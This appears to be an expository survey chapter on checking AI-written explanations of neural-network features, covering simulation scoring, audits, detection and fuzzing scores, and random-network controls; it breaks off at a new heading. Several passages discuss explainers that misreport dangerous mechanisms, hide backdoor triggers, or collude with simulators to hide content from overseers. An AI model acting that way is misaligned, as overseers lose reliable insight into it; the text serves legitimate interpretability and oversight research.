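# Checking AI-written explanations of neural networks without trusting the explainer

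## What it means to check an explanation instead of trusting its author

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that seeks to explain the behaviour of neural networks by studying their internal computations. Developers choose a network's architecture and training procedure, but training sets the parameters, often billions of them, and nobody designs the resulting mechanism by hand. An explanation in this field is a claim about part of that mechanism, such as that one unit responds to legal language or that a few components together copy a name from earlier in a text. People wrote the first such explanations, but AI systems now write many of them, so researchers need a way to tell whether an explanation is right without relying on the system that wrote it.

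The *subject model* is the network under study. The *explainer* is the person or AI system that writes the explanation. The *verifier* is the procedure that accepts, rejects or scores the explanation, regardless of who wrote it.

### The parts of a language model

Most of the subject models are language models of a type called the transformer. Such a model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the token that comes next. For each token it holds a long list of numbers, the *residual stream*, and every layer adds something to that list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the work of one layer as two additions (a rescaling step left aside):

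*h*′ = *h* + Attn(*h*)

*h*″ = *h*′ + MLP(*h*′)

Attn stands for a group of *attention heads* working in parallel. Each head gives the positions in the text different weights and brings information from the heavily weighted ones to the current token. MLP stands for a block that processes each token separately. It expands the list of numbers into a longer one, applies a simple nonlinear function to every entry, and shrinks the result back to the original length. Each entry in the longer list is a *neuron*, and its value on a given token is its *activation*. Researchers also use "activations" for whole lists of internal values, including the residual stream. Because every component adds its output to one shared sum, an experimenter can remove or replace a single component's contribution.

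Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that many neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated kinds of input, which makes them inconvenient units of explanation. A common hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than its activations have entries, so concepts must share neurons. Researchers therefore often look for *features*, which are directions in activation space, each taken to stand for one concept. A feature's strength on a given token is how far the activation extends along that direction.

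The usual tool for finding features is a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small network that learns to rewrite an activation *h* as a sum of a few directions from a long list. This gives *h* ≈ *Dz*, where the columns of *D* are the directions and *z* holds their strengths, nearly all of them zero. Training minimises ‖*h* − *Dz*‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁. The first term penalises poor reconstruction, the second penalises many or large strengths, and λ sets the balance. The SAE doesn't name the directions, so somebody has to look at what activates each one and say what it stands for. Even a good reconstruction doesn't establish that the subject model computes with these directions. Barez and colleagues warn that an SAE may reconstruct the right activations in a different way from how the model produces them.

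A *circuit* is a subset of components, with the connections between them, that carries out one task. The standard example is a circuit that completes repeated sequences. A model given the tokens A B C A B should predict C. One attention head writes into each position which token came just before it, so the position of C stores the information that B came before it. At the second B, a later head uses this information to attend to the position of C and raises the probability of C. In a two-layer attention-only model, these two kinds of head are enough to complete repeated sequences.

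### Patching, ablation and steering

That account of the repeated sequence makes causal claims, which an experimenter can test by interfering with the computation. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution by replacing it with zero, its average, or its value on a random input. If the account is right, ablating the head that records previous tokens should make the network worse at predicting C. The choice of replacement matters because the rest of the network may never receive a value of zero from that component in normal use.

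*Activation patching* replaces an activation with the one from another input. The experimenter runs the model on a source text and on a base text, copies one component's activation from the source run into the base run, and measures how far the output moves. A common score is

(patched − base) / (source − base),

where each term is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a certain word. A score near 1 means that the patched component carries most of the difference between the two texts, and a score near 0 means that it carries little. The score can also leave that range altogether, which makes it awkward to read.

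*Steering* means adding a direction to a model's activations and checking whether its output changes. To find a direction against flattery, for example, researchers can average the activations over replies that hold to an honest assessment and subtract the average over replies that give way to the user. A change in output shows that the direction has an effect, but not that it is the model's only representation of the concept. Directions drawn from one set of examples also often work less well on related tasks.

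Researchers use these operations to test whether a circuit is necessary (the behaviour fails without it) and sufficient (the behaviour survives when patching disrupts everything else). According to Barez and colleagues, circuits are rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in a behaviour. Even an honest and careful explanation may therefore be incomplete.

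### Why AI systems write explanations, and why their word is not enough

SAEs have extracted millions of features from large models. At one minute per feature, one person working full-time would take about eight years to interpret a million of them, so researchers use language models to explain them instead. The explainer usually receives a sample of texts that strongly activate a feature and writes a short description, such as "Python code that reads and writes files".

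An AI-written explanation may be wrong, and one explainer can repeat the same mistake across every feature it labels, whereas many human readers would make different mistakes. The explanation may also be a guess. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which systems solved standard benchmarks for putting activations into words without any access to the subject model's internals, so a correct answer on such a benchmark does not establish that the explainer found it in the network. Training that rewards users' approval may also favour explanations that users like to hear, and a capable system with aims of its own might deliberately describe a dangerous mechanism as harmless. The evidence for guessing is experimental, but the survey presents this deliberate misreporting as something that capable models might do.

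Explanations written by people need checking too. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) begins with a case in which two research teams proposed contradictory mechanisms for how the same model solves the same algorithmic task. Later work found both explanations incomplete. The teams' reputations could not have resolved the disagreement, and the field had no agreed standard for resolving it.

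### Results that arrive with certificates

Computer scientists have long dealt with untrusted sources, and one of their methods is to demand a result that is hard to find but easy to check. For example, a program looking for a divisor of 147,573,952,589,676,412,927 by trying each whole number in turn, starting from 2, needs more than 193 million divisions to find one. But anyone given the factors 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287 can confirm them with one multiplication. The check is equally reliable whether the factors came from a good algorithm, a lucky guess or a known liar. For suitably chosen numbers with many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find the factors in a practical amount of time, but multiplying them is still easy.

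Multiplying the factors confirms only that their product is the original number. It doesn't show whether the factors are prime, and a checker that doesn't exclude the number 1 would accept "1 times the number itself" as a factorisation.

*Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs built on this principle. A certifying algorithm takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a *certificate*, or witness, *w*. A separate checker then decides whether *w* proves that *y* is correct for *x*. The user doesn't need to understand or trust the algorithm, but the checker must be simple, and it must be easy to see why the certificate proves the output correct.

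Suppose a program claims that 18 is the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198. Division confirms that 18 divides both. To show that no larger number does, the program supplies a certificate, the integers 4 and −5, for which 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must divide the left side, and therefore also 18, so it cannot exceed 18. A reader can confirm the claim this way without searching through larger candidates.

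Checking an explanation still requires trusting the checker. In *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations*, Alkassar, Böhme and colleagues (2013) say we need to prove that the checker accepts exactly the valid certificates and that a valid certificate implies a correct output. They proved both by machine for several checkers modelled on LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. One of these checkers was for matchings, which are sets of edges in a graph that share no endpoints. LEDA's documentation of the matching algorithm ran to 15 pages, but the checker fitted on one, and its correctness had seemed evident because it was so short. While working on the proof, they found that the checker never tested whether the edges of the proposed matching belonged to the graph.

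Proof-carrying code applies the same idea to programs from strangers. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) describes a version in which the core of an operating system publishes a safety policy, and every program that runs there must come with a formal proof that it obeys the policy. Necula, in *Proof-Carrying Code*, contrasts this with accepting code because a trusted person has signed it, which he considers weak because trusted people also make errors and sometimes act maliciously. The receiving computer works out from the code what the proof has to establish, and then checks the proof. If someone tampers with the code and the proof still passes, the altered code is safe too. The receiver still has to trust the small program that checks proofs and the soundness of the policy, but the receiver chose both the program and the policy.

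### Soundness, completeness and two kinds of bad explainer

Theorists judge a verifier by two properties, soundness and completeness. *Machine Reasoning Explainability* (2020) defines them as used in interactive proofs, where one party tries to convince another. *Soundness* means that nobody, however dishonest, can get the verifier to accept a false statement. *Completeness* means that every true statement has some proof the verifier accepts. Neither property is useful alone, since a verifier can be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything.

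Practical verifiers often give up some completeness to keep soundness. *FAME* (2026), a method for formally proving explanations of a network's decisions, computes deliberately wide bounds that contain the network's true values. If the property holds throughout the bounds, it holds for the network. If it fails somewhere within them, the verifier can only return "don't know", because the failure may occur only at values the network never produces. An explanation that such a verifier rejects is therefore unproven, but it may still be true.

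Soundness requires a check to hold up against any explainer, however dishonest, which is a much stronger demand than a good record against ordinary errors. Suppose a neuron responds to legal language and also to a rare password that unlocks hidden behaviour. The label "legal language" will predict its activity almost perfectly on any ordinary collection of texts, because the password never occurs there. A mistaken explainer might arrive at this label by chance, but a misleading one would look for labels like it because they pass the test.

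*Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) observes that when a certifying program produces a wrong output, the error escapes notice only if the checker also misses the invalid certificate. These faults seldom coincide by accident, but an explainer that knows the checker's gap can make them coincide every time. Past reliability under accidental faults is therefore weaker evidence that the check will work against such an explainer.

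One way to measure how well a classifier resists deception is to build a deceiver and test the classifier against it. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) pairs a classifier, Arthur, with two provers that show it selected concepts from an input. Merlin selects concepts that should let Arthur name the right class, and his success rate measures completeness. Morgana selects concepts meant to produce a wrong answer. Arthur may abstain, and the rate at which Morgana fails measures soundness. *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (2022) also measures both properties on test data because, it argues, modern models are too complex to derive a guarantee from a realistic number of training examples. A low error rate therefore applies only to the inputs tried and to a deceiver as strong as Morgana, and a stronger one might fool Arthur more often.

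A verifier that contains a language model can also reject good arguments and accept bad ones near the limit of that model's competence. *Trust but Verify* (2026) examines language models as judges of other models' answers. Their verdicts separated reliable from unreliable answers on chemistry and physics questions that the judge had enough knowledge to probe. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, accepted and rejected answers were almost equally accurate. A judge would face the same problem with an explainer more capable than itself.

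### From a sentence to a prediction

Unlike a factorisation, the explanation "this neuron detects legal language" has no exact meaning before anyone checks it. It is unclear whether a newspaper report of a trial or a parody of a contract counts as legal language, whether "detects" requires the neuron to stay inactive on everything else, and whether the rest of the model must use the signal. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that labelling a feature a "borzoi detector" may reflect a person's subjective choice, and that several descriptions can fit the same observations.

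Sharkey and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis that still needs validation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as valid only if it yields testable predictions. The legal-language label can yield several. The neuron should be active on contracts and statutes and inactive on recipes. Ablating it should make the model worse at continuing a contract. Steering with it should make an ordinary letter read more like a contract. One of these predictions can hold while another fails. If later layers don't use the neuron's output, its activity may track legal text perfectly while ablation changes nothing. A verifier that checks one prediction has certified only that prediction, on the inputs it used, and someone must still judge how far the result supports the English description. It also matters who chooses the prediction, because an explainer free to pick its own test could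 pick one that its false claim would pass. In proof-carrying code, by contrast, the receiver writes the policy in advance.

Existing tests make this translation in very different ways. For example, OpenAI's test checks whether a second model can predict a neuron's activations from its description, while compact proofs use an explanation to shorten the proof of a guarantee about the subject model's performance. Four questions make these tests comparable. What does the explainer submit? What does the verifier compute from it, and on which inputs? Which false claim could pass, by accident or by design? What must a user still take on trust after the explanation passes? In the factorisation example above, the explainer submits two numbers and the verifier multiplies them. A false claim that a composite factor is prime could pass, and the user must still trust the multiplication routine.

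## OpenAI's test of whether a second model can predict a neuron from its description

One way to test a description such as "this neuron detects legal language" is to give it to a reader who has never observed the neuron and ask when the neuron will be active. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used language models for every part of this test. They studied neurons in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them. Both models are now several generations old, but researchers still use the method, called *simulation scoring*, and several later tests began as attempts to improve it.

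### How the test works

The test starts by collecting texts that strongly activate the neuron. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) reports that the OpenAI team ran GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and drew the explainer's examples from the 20 with the highest activations, because these led to better descriptions than random texts did. The explainer, GPT-4, received each example as a list of tokens, each paired with the neuron's activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and wrote a short description of what the neuron responds to.

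A second copy of GPT-4, the *simulator*, then received the description and some other texts, but no activations. For every token, it assigned a probability to each level from 0 to 10, and its prediction was the average level weighted by those probabilities. If it put 70 per cent on level 0, 20 per cent on level 5 and 10 per cent on level 10, the prediction was 2.

The score is the Pearson correlation between the true activations *a* and the predictions *â*, taken over all the tokens of all the texts together:

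*r* = cov(*a*, *â*) / (σ(*a*) σ(*â*))

Here cov is the covariance, which measures how much the two rise and fall together, and σ is the standard deviation. A score of 1 means the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the activations, and a score near 0 means they have little or no linear relation. Doubling every prediction or adding a constant to all of them leaves *r* unchanged, so the simulator has to get the pattern of activity right but not its size.

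Most neurons are inactive on most texts, so a small random sample might contain almost no activity to predict. The team therefore also scored descriptions on a mixture of texts. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023), an audit of the method, describes this mixture as ten excerpts, five with the neuron's top activations and five chosen at random.

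Bills and colleagues also devised a more demanding version, *ablation scoring*. While GPT-2 XL runs, the experimenter replaces the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measures how much the model's next-token probabilities change. Call this distance *D*(sim), and call *D*(mean) the distance when the activations are replaced with their average. The score is 1 − *D*(sim)/*D*(mean). It equals 1 if using the predictions leaves the probabilities unchanged, and 0 if it changes them as much as using the average does. Ablation scoring takes a lot of computation, and the team mostly relied on the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable proxy.

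### The scores

OpenAI released descriptions and scores for all 307,200 neurons. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, meaning that, as measured with GPT-4, they account for most of the neuron's strongest activity, but the vast majority scored poorly. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) gives the average score as 0.151. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when OpenAI applied the method to larger subject models.

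Human contractors wrote better descriptions than GPT-4 and were also better simulators. A low score could therefore mean that the description is wrong, that the simulator failed to apply a correct one, or that the neuron responds to so many unrelated things that no short description would fit. The test can reject true descriptions, so it isn't complete in the sense used for interactive proofs.

The team found several ways to raise the scores. One was to ask GPT-4 to think of possible counterexamples and then revise its description using the neuron's activations on them. Using a larger explainer also helped, as did training the subject model with different activation functions (the simple nonlinear functions inside each MLP block). The largest gain came from describing directions in activation space instead of individual neurons. The team started from a random direction, described it, adjusted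 the direction to fit the simulator's predictions more closely, and repeated the process. In layer 10 the resulting directions scored 0.718 on average, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. This shows that easily described directions exist, but the search selected them for being easy to describe, so their scores are little evidence of whether the network uses them.

### How a half-wrong description can score well

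Leo Gao, one of the paper's authors, found a neuron that responds to the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and he was the first on the team to notice that the descriptions were too broad. The example below uses a simplified version of his neuron to show how the score treats such a description. Each word counts as one token, the neuron is active on "stop" only after "don't", and its description is "the word stop".

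| Word | don't | stop | here | don't | stop | there | bus | stop | full | stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True activation | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The true activations average 0.2, the predictions average 0.4, and the products of the two average 0.2, so the covariance is 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.12. The standard deviations are about 0.40 and 0.49, which gives a correlation of about 0.61. Two of the four predicted activations are wrong, so the description has a *precision* (the share of predicted activations that occur) of 0.5. Its *recall* (the share of real activations that it predicts) is 1.

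The score also rises with the amount of irrelevant text. Adding 990 words on which both the neuron and the prediction are zero would raise the correlation to about 0.71, although the description is no better. For rare activations that are either on or off, the correlation is close to the square root of precision times recall.

EleutherAI, a research group that built a cheaper alternative, says simulation scoring is biased toward recall. The bias comes from the choice of texts, not from the formula, which penalises missed and false activations equally. If a neuron responds to "don't stop" but not to "bus stop", the five strongest excerpts are sure to contain "don't stop", but "bus stop" appears only if one of the ten excerpts happens to mention it. If none does, the description "the word stop" gets a perfect score.

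Huang and colleagues calculate how likely the test is to miss such an error. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" and the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If a fraction *p* of all excerpts contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − (1 − *p*)⁵, or roughly 5*p*. If one excerpt in a thousand mentions 2001, the random excerpts expose the mistake about once in 200 tests. The strongest excerpts would catch this error more often, because texts about 2000 often mention 2001 as well, but they wouldn't help as much with less closely related words. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) adds that the problem gets worse as SAEs grow and their features become rarer and more specific, and that measuring precision with GPT-4 as the simulator is extremely expensive.

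Simulation scores also depend on which texts are sampled. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored the same SAE features on different random draws from one collection of texts, then calculated how much of the variation in scores came from stable differences between features. For simulation scores on two subject models, none of it did. The reliability coefficients were −0.02 and −0.05, where 1 would mean perfect agreement between draws. Rewording the descriptions while keeping the texts fixed gave coefficients of 0.86 and 0.93. The simulator thus responds to a description's meaning rather than its wording, but any one feature's score on one small sample is close to random.

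Predictions that ignore the description can also beat GPT-4's average score. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined 400 neurons from OpenAI's release, on which GPT-4's simulator scored 0.160 on average. The released files list the five strongest texts first, and a rule that predicts activity on every token of those five scored 0.227. Chen found this rule after looking at the data, and GPT-4's simulator could not have used it because it never saw the order of the texts. But the result shows that a simulator could beat GPT-4's average just by telling the active texts from the random ones, without knowing which words in them matter. The descriptions did carry some information. When Chen used a newer commercial model as the simulator, it scored 0.197 with the right descriptions and 0.017 after he shuffled them among the neurons.

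### The audit by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues examined the descriptions that scored highest on OpenAI's test. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of at least 0.8, which were the top 0.6 per cent.

In what the researchers call the *observational mode*, they treat a description as the claim that a neuron is active on every string the description covers and on no others. To find covered strings on which the neuron was inactive, they had GPT-3.5, an earlier OpenAI model, list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one into a sentence, then checked whether the neuron was active there. To find strings the description missed, they searched a large body of text for tokens that activated the neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether the description covered them. They also checked the sentences by hand, found more than 95 per cent of them valid,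 and removed the faulty and ambiguous ones.

Average precision was 0.64, meaning that the neurons were active on about two thirds of what their descriptions covered. Average recall was 0.50, meaning that the descriptions covered half of what activated the neurons. One neuron with the description "days of the week" was active in a sentence about Wednesday, inactive in one about Thursday, and active in one about Philadelphia. The average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.56, compared with 0 for descriptions paired with neurons at random.

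Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a faint response weighed as much as a strong one, whereas OpenAI's correlation scores depend mostly on strong responses. The low threshold lowers recall, because a description of the neuron's strongest activity needn't cover its faint responses. It also raises precision, since even a faint response to "Thursday" would have counted in the description's favour. The precision of 0.64 is therefore stronger evidence against the descriptions than the recall is.

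Within the sample, higher scores on OpenAI's test didn't go with better results in the audit (the correlation was −0.1). This is weak evidence, because all 300 scores lay between 0.8 and 1, and such a narrow range would hide most relationships. If scores for GPT-2's neurons vary with the choice of texts as much as van der Ben and colleagues found for SAE features, some of the 300 were also in the top group only because of which texts happened to be drawn.

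The *intervention mode* tests whether the model uses the neuron in the way the description suggests. It is a form of activation patching in which the experimenter predicts the new output beforehand. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model answers 2024. If a neuron represents the year, replacing its value with the one it had on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. If the model still answers 2024, the neuron didn't represent the year in a way the model used for this task.

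For this test Huang and colleagues also used descriptions outside the top 0.6 per cent. They chose a few common concepts, such as numbers, verbs and locations, which together cover about 80,000 of the descriptions. The tasks included converting units, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capital cities. Since a model may spread a concept over many neurons, they swapped groups of neurons at once, from the top 1 per cent of a ranking up to every neuron in the layer. They compared three ways of ranking the neurons: by GPT-4's explanation score, at random, and by how closely each neuron's measured activity followed the words in question.

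Neurons chosen by measured activity had by far the largest effect, while those chosen by GPT-4's scores had about as much effect as random ones on most tasks. Number neurons chosen by GPT-4's scores did better than random ones, but still had far less effect than neurons chosen by measured activity. Huang and colleagues found no task in which swapping a single neuron changed the model's answer in the predicted way, and concluded that they had no evidence that the neurons causally mediate the concepts in their descriptions.

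This null result is good evidence that GPT-4's scores are a poor guide to which neurons to edit, at least in GPT-2 XL and on these tasks, because the same experiment did find an effect for neurons chosen by measured activity. Finding no effect from a single neuron is much weaker evidence against its description. If several hundred neurons represent the same concept, swapping one of them may change nothing even though its description is correct. A neuron may also matter in some task that nobody tried. Huang and colleagues accept this, and argue only that every failed task should lower our confidence. The result also doesn't refute OpenAI's claim, because OpenAI said in its summary that the method describes a neuron's response to text and leaves out its effects on later computation. The simulator did not test whether the model uses a neuron described as representing years to reason about years.

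Some of the descriptions were too vague to grade with confidence. More than 30 per cent of the descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes the question mark, and the method provides no way to decide. They would prefer explanations in a formal language, such as a programming language, because it has exact rules of interpretation.

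### Training an explainer on the score

Developers can train explainers to score higher on this test. Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, did this for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a model with 458,752 MLP neurons. An explainer wrote 50 candidate descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, a simulator scored them, and the team trained the explainer to produce the highest-scoring ones. They then sampled 25 descriptions from the trained explainer for each neuron in the model and kept the one that scored highest. The whole process cost about five cents per neuron.

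Selecting explanations by score can find a precise pattern that most candidates miss, as it did for one neuron. One candidate, "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", scored 0.01, while another, a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", scored 0.86.

On 100 random neurons, the automated descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. The expert could also revise each description after seeing its score, but made only about three attempts per neuron. Both averages come from texts that weren't used to choose the descriptions, so fitting the test texts doesn't explain the difference. The automated descriptions may have scored higher partly because they were fitted to the simulator, which Choi and colleagues had also trained, first on randomly chosen descriptions and then on descriptions that its earlier version had ranked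 highest. They warn that a simulator trained this way can learn links between descriptions and activations that people can't interpret, and then give high scores to descriptions that are less useful to people.

To check whether the trained explainer was writing descriptions that only the trained simulator could use well, they repeated the comparison with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, which hadn't been trained for the task, as the simulator. The automated descriptions still scored higher on average, 0.38 to 0.34, but they won on 65 of the 100 neurons, down from 75. Most of their advantage therefore doesn't depend on using the trained simulator. Both averages fell, but that would be expected in any case, since a simulator trained for the task should be better at it. However, both simulators belong to the Llama family, and neither comparison measured how well a person could predict the neurons from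 the same descriptions.

*Self-CTRL* (2026) applies similar training beyond single neurons, to a language model's descriptions of its own behaviour. It scores each description by how well an outside simulator can use it to predict what the model will do. A model's statement that it refuses a prompt if and only if the prompt contains the word "bomb" deserves a high score if it is true, even if the policy is foolish.

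### Misleading descriptions

A checker that multiplies two factors can read them in only one way, but the simulator is a language model reading free text. The score depends on what the text leads the simulator to predict, so a description could score well even if a person would take it to mean something else. Bills and colleagues were aware of this risk and checked that people also preferred the descriptions that scored well. That result is reassuring about descriptions from GPT-4 when its prompt simply asks for an explanation, but it doesn't cover an explainer that has learned to raise the score or one that is trying to mislead.

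*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) recommends using different models as explainer and simulator. Otherwise, a model might describe a neuron in an uninterpretable code, or using a concept it misunderstands, and still score well because the simulator shares the code or the misunderstanding. Lermen, Dziemian and Pérez-Campanero Antolín (2025), in *Deceptive Automated Interpretability*, showed that an explainer and a simulator instructed to collude could keep scores high while hiding content from an overseer. Using separate models makes a shared code less likely, but models trained on much the same text may still share misunderstandings.

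People could make the simulator's predictions themselves, since they can use only what a description means to a human reader. But the expert in Choi and colleagues' study needed 3.6 minutes per neuron to write descriptions, and predicting an activation for every word of ten excerpts would hardly be quicker. At that rate, checking every neuron in GPT-2 XL once would take more than 18,000 hours. People could check a random sample instead, which would reveal widespread deception but would probably miss a single false description of a dangerous neuron.

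Even a perfect reader would pass some misleading descriptions. In OpenAI's procedure, the researchers choose the test texts, so the explainer can't pick an easy test. But the explainer's own examples come from the same collection, so they show roughly what the test will contain. An explainer with information about the secret password in the earlier legal-language example could therefore leave it out of the description without lowering its score, as long as the password isn't in any of the 50,000 texts.

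## Scoring features by what activates them and by what they change

Simulation scoring needs a prediction for every token, which takes too much compute for an SAE with millions of features. EleutherAI's pipeline needs only a prediction of whether the feature is active. In *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) argue that this loses little information, because an SAE feature is zero on almost every token and most of the variation in its activity is between zero and not zero. They also devised a score for what a feature does to the model's output.

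### Detection and fuzzing

The pipeline runs the subject model, Gemma 2 9B or Llama 3.1 8B, on 10 million tokens of text and records where each feature is active. For each feature, the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, reads 40 excerpts of 32 tokens each, with the active tokens marked, and writes a description. Paulo and colleagues estimate that this step costs $200 for a million features. Another language model, the *scorer*, then uses the description to complete one or both of two tests.

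In *detection*, the scorer reads whole excerpts and decides which ones activate the feature, without having to identify the word responsible. In *fuzzing*, some words in each excerpt are marked, and the scorer decides whether the marked words are the ones that activate the feature.

Fuzzing and detection scores can disagree. Suppose a feature is active on the word "the", but only in sports reports, and the description is "the word 'the'". In fuzzing, the scorer accepts marks on "the" and rejects marks on other words, so it is nearly always right. In detection, almost every excerpt contains "the", so the scorer accepts nearly all of them, and if half the excerpts are inactive, about half its answers are wrong. A description that gets the words right but the context wrong can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection, which is one reason Paulo and colleagues recommend using more than one score.

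With 100 excerpts per feature and Llama 70B as the scorer, scoring 100,000 features costs $588 by detection and $676 by fuzzing. The cheapest form of simulation costs about $3,600 and requires token probabilities that the providers of leading commercial models don't release. Predicting one token at a time avoids that requirement but costs $18,700.

Of the new scores, fuzzing agrees best with simulation. It also agrees best with people, who rated how well 81 descriptions fitted a total of 700 excerpts. The rank correlation with their ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing, 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. A cheaper method, which compares numerical representations of the description and the excerpts, costs about $50 per 100,000 features, but its correlation was only 0.32. The raters chose among four answers, from "not related to the text" to "describes the activation", so they could not mark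 a description down for fitting many other texts as well.

The choice of examples affects both the description and its score. Descriptions based on a feature's strongest activations are concise and specific, but they often fail on weaker ones. Descriptions based on the whole range cover more cases but can be too broad to be informative. Testing only on the strongest activations would hide the failures on weaker ones, so Paulo and colleagues drew ten test excerpts from each tenth of the activation range when they compared ways of writing descriptions. They also added 100 inactive excerpts, and they acknowledge that how to choose these needs more work.

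### Rare features in a balanced test

Half of the excerpts in that test activate the feature, but in ordinary text almost none would. Suppose a feature is active on 1 token in 1,000, and a description correctly classifies 95 per cent of the active tokens and 95 per cent of the inactive ones. It scores 95 per cent on a balanced test. In a million tokens of ordinary text, it would give these results:

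| | Description predicts active | Description predicts inactive | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature active | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Feature inactive | 49,950 | 949,050 | 999,000 |

Only 950 of the 50,900 tokens that match the description activate the feature, a precision of 1.9 per cent. The description is therefore a poor way to find the feature's activity, but it is still informative, because a matching token is almost 19 times as likely to activate the feature as a random token.

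If *p* is the share of tokens that activate the feature, *r* the share of those that the description identifies, and *f* the share of inactive tokens that it wrongly picks out, then

precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)).

For a rare feature, *f* has to be about as small as *p* for half of the predicted activations to be right. In the example, the description could wrongly accept at most about one inactive token in 1,000. A test with 100 inactive cases is too small to establish that. A description that wrongly accepts 3 per cent of inactive cases has about a 5 per cent chance of making no errors on all 100, but its precision in ordinary text would be about 3 per cent.

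The problem is less severe for detection, which classifies excerpts instead of tokens. If active tokens are scattered independently, about 3 per cent of 32-token excerpts contain one, and precision rises to 38 per cent. But many features are active on far fewer than 1 token in 1,000. In an SAE with 131,000 features, Paulo and colleagues found that on average 30 per cent of the features in a layer were active no more than 200 times in 10 million tokens, or at most once in every 50,000. For a feature that rare, the same error rates would give a precision of about 1 per cent even for excerpts.

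Balanced tests are still in use. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) reports an average score of 0.866 for the neurons of a new architecture and 0.605 for those of a conventional model that predicts text equally well, using 10 active and 10 inactive examples per neuron. The comparison is informative because the test was the same for both models, but 0.866 is not the precision in ordinary text. The terminology can also mislead. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls the score in SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, "average precision", but its formula gives accuracy, the share of correct answers across active and inactive sequences.

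*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) found that simulation scores were significantly lower on random texts alone than on the usual mixture of top and random texts. The mixture, an easier test, had exaggerated the scores, but SAE features still outscored the alternatives on random texts.

### High scores for untrained networks

A feature can also have an accurate description when the network has learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on open language models from the Pythia family, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They also trained SAEs on copies with random parameters. Some copies kept the trained token embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens as they enter the network, while others had random embeddings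 too. A third version was the original model before any training.

Heap and colleagues then described and scored 100 features from each SAE, mostly with fuzzing. They reported the scores as AUROC, the probability that the scorer ranks a randomly chosen correct example above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. The scores differed more for small models, consistent with earlier work in which such scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

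Random networks can get high scores because text already has structure before any layer processes it. Suppose an input vector already has the form that an SAE is designed to recover, *x* = *Dz* with few nonzero entries in *z*. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*, which changes the directions but keeps the same few entries of *z* active, so an SAE may still recover them. Real networks also have nonlinear layers, but Heap and colleagues found signs in small artificial networks that random nonlinear layers can preserve or even increase this kind of sparsity. As a control, they gave the trained model a new random vector every time a token appeared. Tokens then had no consistent representation, and the scores fell almost to chance.

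Descriptions of features in a random network may be true. If a direction is active whenever the word "seven" appears, "the word 'seven'" correctly describes it. But the description's score isn't evidence that training produced the feature or that the model uses it. A high average score for an SAE therefore doesn't establish that the SAE has found the model's learned mechanisms.

Entropy did distinguish trained models from random ones. For each feature, Heap and colleagues calculated the share *p*ₜ of its activity that falls on each token *t*, then the entropy of these shares, −Σ *p*ₜ log *p*ₜ. The entropy is zero if the feature responds to a single token and grows as its activity spreads over more tokens. It rose in later layers of trained models but tended to stay low in random ones, because their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. High entropy alone doesn't indicate an abstract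 concept, though, since the control with inconsistent token vectors had high entropy throughout.

The paper's original title was *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. Heap and colleagues revised the title and text to direct the criticism at the metrics, and they say explicitly that they do not claim SAEs capture only what a random network contains. They recommend running every such evaluation on a random network as well.

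### What a feature does to the output

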